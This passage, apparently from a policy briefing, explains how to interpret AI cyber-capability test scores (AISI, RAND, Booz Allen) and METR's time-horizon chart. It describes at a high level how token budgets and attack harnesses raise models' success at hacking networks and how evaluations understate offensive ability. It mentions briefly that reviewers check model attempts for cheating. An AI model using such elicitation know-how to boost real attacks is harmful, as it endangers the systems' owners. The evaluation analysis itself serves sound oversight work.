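The highest possible score may also be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws, models try to use each flaw to take control of a program. Its developers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. A model that scored 60% would then have succeeded on about 92% of the usable flaws, but a reader who assumed a maximum of 100% would think it had much more room to improve.

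A small gain can also result from the choice of tasks. AISI's comparison set has only eight expert tasks, so a model that learns to reliably solve one more gains 12.5 points. Someone who knows only that the score rose can't tell whether the model has improved broadly or has just learned to solve one more task.

### What ten attempts can establish

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the "exact" binomial interval, a more cautious method than the formula in the previous section, gives a 95% range of roughly 7% to 65%. At the bottom of that range the model completes about one attack in fifteen, and at the top about two in three. The 30% score may therefore be far too high or far too low.

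AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as Mythos Preview in April. A journalist could fairly report that the two models had the same score, but the tie is not reliable evidence that they were equally capable.

AISI would need around 80 attempts to reduce the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way. It estimates that one full-length run costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 80 runs of a similarly priced model would cost about $7,000, which is a small amount by government standards.

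More attempts at the same tasks can't make up for a shortage of tasks, however. Five runs of eight expert tasks produce 40 results but cover only eight problems. If AISI ran a model on The Last Ones a thousand times, it would know very precisely how well the model attacks that network but would learn little about how well it attacks others.

### When a failure is taken for an inability

After Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, someone briefing an energy regulator could easily have said that "the model can't attack industrial systems." AISI had warned against that reading. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. A regulator reassured by that briefing would have had to reconsider in May, when the newer checkpoint succeeded on Cooling Tower three times.

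Bad luck can also make a failure falsely reassuring. A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. A model may also fail because it ran out of computing budget before it could finish.

### Computing budget

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may read and write during an attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models' scores were still rising at that limit. Each published score was therefore a minimum under those conditions, which a larger budget would have raised.

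A tight token limit lowers scores most on the hardest tasks, because they take the longest. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its CTF tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 20 million, it would have recorded ten failures for Mythos Preview and no jump.

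AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A company that had set its danger threshold at 20% would classify that model as safe at the smaller budget and unsafe at the larger one. The larger budget would not deter many criminals, because the average attempt cost about $10 when AISI ran its tests at the 50-million-token limit.

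Newer models benefit more from a large token budget than older ones, so a limit that once made little difference can hide more progress with each generation. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons because it makes results comparable over the years and keeps scores below the maximum. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the best models can do, so an official who quotes such a score as a model's full ability will underestimate the model.

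The effect of a larger budget varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra budget barely helped on a set of medical conversations, and added little on two software engineering benchmarks whose usual budgets were already large. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model would score high with a larger budget, but there is strong evidence that small budgets understate ability on cyber tasks.

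### The harness, and what an open contest found

The harness, meaning the software around the model, can matter as much as the budget. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how a team at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, spent five weeks improving the harness for GPT-4o. The team reached a 92% success rate on a popular set of CTF tasks, where earlier testers had reported rates of up to 40% for the same model.

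Petrov and Volkov then asked whether outsiders could do this faster. In March 2025 they ran an open contest with 20 CTF tasks and $7,500 in prizes. They used their own agent's earlier results to set the difficulty so that AI agents would solve about half of the tasks. Four of the seven agents that entered solved 19, while Palisade's older agent solved 14. One team that solved 19 had spent about 500 hours on its harness, and another had spent 17. A single testing team can easily miss an approach that works, and a contest with a small prize is an inexpensive way to find it.

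A bigger contest later that month showed how much a harness can lower a score. Palisade's adaptation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was one of the agents that had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the earlier contest, but it solved only 5 of 62 in this one. About two thirds of the new challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its harness to do. Anyone who saw only the second score would have badly underestimated the model.

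Contest rankings can also mislead, because a rank depends on when it is recorded and which teams are counted. An agent called CAI solved 20 challenges in the bigger contest within three hours, and its developers then stopped it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that it was in 22nd place at that moment. Human teams carried on for days, and Petrov and Volkov list CAI, with the same 20 challenges, in 859th place. Both ranks are correct. The final rank put CAI in about the top 10% of all registered teams, but in the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge.

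Comparisons with humans also depend on which humans are chosen. At a contest in November 2025, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage was only 1.69 times, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, so the claim that "AI beats human hackers" was true for the typical entrant but not for the strongest.

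### Booz Allen's ranking

Booz Allen, an American defence and technology consultancy, tested models without a harness (supporting software) and then found that this left a lot out. In its tests for *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), 18 American and Chinese models attacked a live test network. Each controlled an attacking computer and entered one command at a time. The firm's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, one for finding software flaws and one for how far the model advanced through an intrusion. Booz Allen based the intrusion score on network records instead of the model's own account.

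Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as software closing a 67-point gap, which is too precise because Booz Allen gave no score for Sonnet with the harness. Even so, a bank that dismissed the 15th-placed model as harmless would underestimate any criminal who used it with a good harness.

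Averaging the two scores can also hide what a particular reader needs to know. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 56 on intrusion and xAI's Grok-4.5 scored 55, but Muse Spark ranked well below Grok overall because it was worse at finding new flaws. A hospital whose software has gone unrepaired for years should care mostly about intrusion, since attackers don't need to discover flaws that are already public.

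The index warrants some caution. Booz Allen says all nine leading models it tested on a real, previously unseen flaw scored zero, but then says Anthropic's models identified the flaw and one could exploit it. The Next Web points out that the report doesn't reconcile these statements, and that Booz Allen had a commercial reason to stress the danger because it released the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks.

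The ranking changed within weeks. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place and three models at the level that only Mythos had reached in September. The best intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70. The update also marks models that refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked special permission from their developers. These results show how well the developers control access, but the models' skill at intrusion remains unknown.

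### RAND's two studies

The clearest case of a reassuring result that went out of date comes from RAND, an American research organisation. AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. All attempted challenges based on three complete attacks.

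AI access made little measurable difference. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. There were hints of an effect on the easiest attack, where the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference wasn't significant either.

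People can easily mistake "not significant" for "no effect". If a trial had 40 novices in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a real benefit of 18 points could still be reported as not significant. The models' safeguards may also have reduced the benefit, since half of the people with AI access had requests refused.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in which researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agents simple instructions that required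 no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

The first study measured how much a chatbot helps a person, while the second measured what an agent does almost alone. Both the models and the way they were used changed between the studies, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference in results. The claim about novices is also an inference, because RAND's own researchers gave the instructions and no novices took part. In one case, an agent used progress a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Still, these reservations are small compared with the change from almost no hard attacks completed to all of them.

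The dates are the most useful part for a decision maker. The trial ended in January, and Opus 4.6, a publicly available model that could overturn its reassuring result, came out in February. The result didn't appear until May. A minister who then read it as evidence that novices weren't yet a threat would have been relying on an accurate description of an earlier period. Careful trials with human participants take months to run and write up, so when models improve this fast, any such trial's results can be out of date by the time they appear.

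The delay matters less when a test finds a danger than when it finds none. If a model could complete an attack in January, people who still have the model can complete it in May, at least until someone fixes the weakness. But a finding that no model can complete the attack may become false with the next release, the next checkpoint or a better harness.

### What CTF scores are good for

CTF scores can be misread in many ways, but they are still some of the most reliable trend data available to officials. An attempt costs about $10, so evaluators can test every new model and repeat old tests. The flag leaves little room for disagreement about whether the model succeeded. Hundreds of CTF contests each year give evaluators new tasks and, as Petrov and Volkov point out, records of how long people took to solve them.

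The same tasks can also show change over several years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put success on apprentice tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview scored above 85%. Differences in sample size or budget could not reasonably account for the whole increase.

CTF scores may also give early warning. A model first completed an expert task in 2025, and the first complete attack on The Last Ones followed in April 2026. Officials who watched the single-skill scores had about a year's notice that complete attacks were becoming more likely. This is only one case, but it fits the explanation for threshold jumps, in which gradual gains on parts of a job come before sudden success on the whole job.

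The strongest objection to CTF scores is that they test only attackers, while AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests of this kind omit this counterbalancing effect. Of the fifteen or so cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, only one explicitly measures defence. A government therefore can't tell from rising CTF scores alone whether its hospitals are becoming easier or harder to attack.

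The other serious objection is that the tests become too easy to measure newer models. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. His team had dismissed those tests as "useless" by late 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). Armadin sells AI security testing and benefits from that view, but AISI has had the same problem with its own private tasks. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

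A rising CTF score is good evidence that a model's skills are improving, and a high score gives a lower bound on what the model can do on exposed systems. Neither is an estimate of how many attacks will succeed. We can conclude much less from a low score, especially if the test used a small budget or a basic harness. If a model scores near the maximum, the test can't show how much better the next model is.

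### The tests that replaced them

By late 2026 evaluators were relying on several kinds of harder tests, some of which use real software flaws instead of puzzles. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of a web browser that runs websites' code. It gives partial credit for each of 16 levels of control that a model gains, so evaluators can see gradual progress before a model succeeds completely. ExploitGym covers many more flaws but gives credit only for a full takeover.

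Other new tests require complete operations. Irregular, a security laboratory that works with AI companies and governments, found that recent models could solve most of its single-task tests, including the hard ones. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, it introduced a suite of realistic attack scenarios that no model it tested had solved. Models soon made progress on Irregular's scenario benchmark, CyScenarioBench. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had scored zero, so the benchmark could still distinguish models that had similar scores on older tests.

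The new tests leave gaps. In June, Epoch AI found no benchmark that measured how well models find flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting flaws that someone has already described, and that still left room for higher scores. Some government results are also classified, so outsiders can't check the conditions behind the scores. In July, The Next Web reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

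The largest gap is active defence. AISI in April 2026 and RAND in June both concluded that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy, and that evaluators need to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Researchers have begun to build such tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes two exercises on simulated networks, with an undefended version for comparison. In the better of two sessions on the undefended version of one exercise, an AI agent took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered.

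Tests with active defenders are more realistic, but their scores will be harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues note that these tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats a weak security team may score higher than a better model that faced a strong one, and scores from different years will be comparable only if the defence stays the same. AISI said in April that it would test models on networks with monitoring and real-time response. Its ranges still lacked active defenders in July, and as of 25 November no post title on AISI's blog referred to results from a defended range.

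## What does METR's time-horizon chart show, and how is it misread?

METR's chart shows each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours.

METR's chart measures AI capability in hours, which everyone understands, whereas few people outside the security industry can picture a capture-the-flag task. The chart has become famous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law and that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. It is also widely misread, which MIT Technology Review blamed on the complexity of its measures, according to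 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How METR builds the chart

METR begins by timing people on a set of tasks. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest took about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on expert judgement for those.

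Each model then attempts each task six times, using software tools, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. How long the model takes doesn't affect its score.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how able the model is, and β reflects how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β and the horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β.

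If a model has α = 4.14 and β = 0.6, with time in minutes, its horizon is 2^(4.14/0.6), or about 120 minutes. The same curve gives its chance of success on tasks of other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This model has a "two-hour horizon", but it fails nearly a quarter of half-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of eight-hour ones. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be about 24 minutes for this model.

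METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, usually on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves. The steady growth therefore comes from the models rather than from METR's formula.

### What the hours don't mean

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, but it is often misread as how long an AI system can work alone. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the March 2025 paper that introduced the measure, included this mistake in a list of common misreadings he later wrote for METR. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An official who misread the horizon might require a human check every two hours on an agent with a two-hour horizon. If the agent worked four times as fast as a person, it would do a full working day's worth of tasks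 between checks.

A model that can run for a long time doesn't necessarily have a long time horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on what came before, as when repeatedly debugging a complex system.

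People also misread the horizon as applying to all work. Kwa reports that when METR used the same method in other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that manages two-hour programming tasks might manage only one to three minutes of clicking through forms, which is closer to what many government offices do. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes.

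AI agents' success rates vary greatly by type of task, even within one technical field. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on the company's training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

The people METR times are also new to each project. They have the instructions but none of the background an employee picks up over months. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee might do the same task in twenty minutes, so "two hours of work" can suggest much more than the model has achieved.

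### Why a task below the horizon may still be unsafe to delegate

Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is little help in working out how short a task must be for the model to reach that rate. Kwa therefore rejects the idea, which executives may assume, that they can hand over any task shorter than the horizon.

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the model's work, since half of the results will be wrong. Suppose a task would take an analyst four hours. If a check takes half an hour, trying the model first and redoing the failures takes an average of 2.5 hours (half an hour plus half of four hours), which saves 1.5 hours. If a check takes three hours, the average is five hours, one hour more than doing the task without the model.

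METR can't measure a model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR had in total. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

A 50% success rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This consistency helps a manager who can learn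 which tasks the model handles reliably.

### Four hours and 49 minutes

Readers can easily miss how uncertain the chart's estimates are. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

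Anyone who hears only "4 hours 49 minutes" will think the estimate is accurate to the minute, and may also draw conclusions from small differences between models. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, but not precise enough to tell a 10% improvement from a 20% one.

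Kwa told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that he expected hype to strip out the caveats whatever METR did. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on METR's next major update, fits his prediction. It says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but never mentions that the estimate refers to a 50% chance of success. It does include another important caveat, that models do worse on work needing judgement.

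### How the models outran the test

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs many tasks that the model sometimes fails. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate falls at a length for which METR has few or no tasks, so one or two unusual results can move it by many hours.

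In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals only temporarily. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate of 12 hours literally, partly because people had guessed, rather than measured, how long many of the longest tasks take humans.

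A horizon estimate of between 5 and 66 hours was poor evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do, but along with earlier results it was enough to make a specialist revise a forecast. In mid-January, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, with ten months of the year left, that forecast already seemed much too low.

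Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Anyone comparing horizons published before and after the correction could have mistaken the change in method for a change in the models.

On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. It added no more models to that version. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The gap between May and November was therefore due to a limit of the test, but on a chart it could easily look like a pause in progress.

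### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published a new version of the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, who draws on a report by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached a time horizon of about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

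With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The 2025 paper estimated a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, or growth of three to four times a year. The difference matters a lot for planning. Kwa and his colleagues extended the slower trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from one working week, or 40 hours, in November 2026, the faster trend would reach one working month in the summer of 2027.

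The accuracy of that calculation depends on the human times, and most of those in the new collection are estimates. METR's title acknowledges that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because timing several experts on week-long tasks would require METR to pay each of them for a week per task, and it would get no usable timing from those who failed.

Results on judgement tasks were much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had still improved at designing evaluations: METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, and the new collection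 has few judgement tasks.

These results suggest that the horizon mostly tracks the kind of work that suits current training methods. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR has mostly chosen tasks that a computer can check so that it can score them. Kwa acknowledges the problem. Any task that a program can grade can also become training material, so it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate how well models do elsewhere. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that the models were weak on them.

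### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

On a logarithmic chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises represent equal gains. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount whenever the time a task takes humans doubles.

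The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that took people half an hour were, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took a few minutes. A model therefore needed only a small improvement to move its horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, and a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to five hours. Their method also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than a version of METR's method, on all twelve measures they tried.

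The finding mainly affects models with horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes, a level that leading models passed long before 2026. Anyone who used the chart to study that period would have seen a jump that was mostly due to the choice of unit. For models with horizons of several hours, the new estimates differ much less from METR's.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's underlying ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled result was unexpectedly almost identical to METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of relative ability on METR's tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, where METR is now working. If difficulty levels off again in that range, ordinary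 progress would look like a sudden jump, and if it rises steeply, real progress would look like a stall.

### A steady trend built from uncertain points

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong nine days after the November update, checks METR's human timings. It accounts for several things that METR's method leaves out, such as the uncertainty in averages based on a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An eight-hour horizon could then really be 3.5 hours or 18 hours.

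Both results can be true because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out of the trend. If METR's experts had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but each model's horizon would still be the same multiple of its predecessor's.

Some of the known errors push the horizons in opposite directions. When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it leaves out failed attempts, though people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including those attempts raised horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But METR thinks its timings are probably too long compared with those of professionals who already know the project, which would make the horizons too long.

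An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, since METR may have had stronger experts on its harder tasks and the data needed to check are not public. Kwa reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has misjudged the length of the long tasks that nobody was timed completing, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The November collection relies even more on estimated times, so the 3.6-month figure deserves less confidence than the older long-run trend.

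If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model whose horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 is only about four months ahead of or behind where the chart puts it. An error of that size makes the chart a poor guide to whether a department can hand over a particular job today, but it matters little to a ministry deciding whether to prepare for much longer tasks within two years.

### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

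The author and investor Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons are far too long for real work. He compares horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

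Naam estimated the horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours, rather than using METR's own measurements, and he notes that critics question whether the index is suitable. His ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than his larger ones, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which use a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model in September. The larger ratios compare the best model from any company with the work done at two particular companies. If Anthropic was well ahead, as other critics suggest, part of the gap would come from differences between the companies' models, not from the difference between tests and real work.

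Critics also say that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which could make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If 15% of the tasks that employees give an agent can't be done as described, the agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Company researchers also know their own projects, so a task that takes them 20 minutes might take one of METR's contractors two hours and would then count as six times longer on METR's chart.

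The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate but is still large. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. If the agents were using a similar model, the difference is more than tenfold. The 46% figure comes from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the agents' performance as uneven. OpenAI says they do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

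Naam's evidence is therefore strong against reading a 40-hour horizon as a week of office work that a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker against the trend. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied, but this covers four months at one company. His title is also too harsh on METR, which itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. His criticism applies better to forecasts that extend the chart to predict when AI will automate research. Kwa also has doubts about these forecasts. He notes that one prominent model of AI timelines relies on an assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. There are few data on this, and changing the assumption can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

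### Why hours travel so well, and what that costs

Nguyen and Fithian consider the link to human time the chart's key idea. A minister who hears that a model scored 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to ask what 160 means, while hours seem to need no explanation. Hours also allow comparisons across a huge range, so one chart can show both a model that could barely look up a fact and one that can do programming work that would take a person several days.

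AI companies have adopted similar language. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate. Two months later, its agents were found to complete fewer than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail many shorter ones. But an official who remembered only "a few days" and "two to four hours" would think the technology had got worse.

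Because time is a familiar unit, people who would ask what "160 points" means hear "a week of work" and go straight to conclusions about staff and salaries. An executive may multiply the hours by a wage, or assume that doubling the horizon doubles how much of a job the company can automate. Kwa warns against the second error in particular. Even if a better model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

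The unit will also become less clear as time horizons grow. People know what an hour of programming involves, but a year-long project usually depends on colleagues, feedback and changes of plan. Kwa asked whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular guidance from a manager, or someone who works completely independently. He concluded that the question had no right answer, because METR had no tasks with that kind of interaction when he wrote. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028.

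## Why do people underestimate exponential growth, and what helps?

Someone who understands METR's hours perfectly well can still misjudge how long the horizon will be in two years, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, however large it has become. With a starting amount N₀ and a doubling time *d*, the amount after time *t* is

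N(*t*) = N₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The exponent, *t*/*d*, is the number of doublings. Over twelve months, a quantity that doubles every seven months doubles 1.7 times and becomes 3.3 times as large, while one that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times and becomes ten times as large. These doubling times are close to METR's older and newer estimates, respectively, for its time horizon.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
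|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 times as large | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 1,024 times |

The same trends amount to growth of about 10% and 21% a month. After three years the faster trend has produced 29 times as much as the slower one, though a minister who hears the monthly rates may expect only about twice as much. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If it is actually four months instead of 3.6, the quantity grows 512-fold in three years, half as much as in the table.

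### The first experiments

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiments on this error. They showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Most people's answers were far too low. In the notation above, a simple formula described them well:

guess = α × N₀ × 2^(β*t*/*d*)

An accurate forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that α was about 1 in the earlier experiments but β was typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 forecasts as if the doubling time were five times as long as it is. If a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, they expect it to grow by 59% in a year, when it will grow tenfold. If it doubles every seven months, they expect 27%. They therefore underestimate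 both trends and miss most of the difference between them.

According to the 1978 paper, showing people a longer series of past figures doesn't cure the problem. Showing the inverse of the growing quantity helps more. For example, a briefing could give the land available per person instead of the number of people per square kilometre. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made much smaller errors with a shrinking quantity than with a growing one. Even so, only about a quarter of the people who saw shrinking series of numbers extrapolated them correctly.

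### Why the error happens

The usual explanation is that people extend a curve as if it were a straight line. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019), from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, uses this to explain why people underestimate how much their savings will grow. Straight lines are a sensible default because they predict many everyday things well enough. Exponential growth also gives little early warning, since the last of ten doublings adds half of the final amount.

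Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula implies instead that people expect growth to speed up, but not by nearly enough. Other researchers have modeled people's beliefs as a mixture of the straight line and the true curve. Briefing readers who imagine a straight line need to learn that growth will accelerate, while those who already know that need help grasping how large the result will be.

Training in mathematics gives only limited protection against underestimating exponential growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, notes that even people with an advanced mathematical education show this bias. Many people without such an education also overestimate their ability to judge exponential growth, so they may see no reason to check their forecasts.

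### Doubling times and time gained

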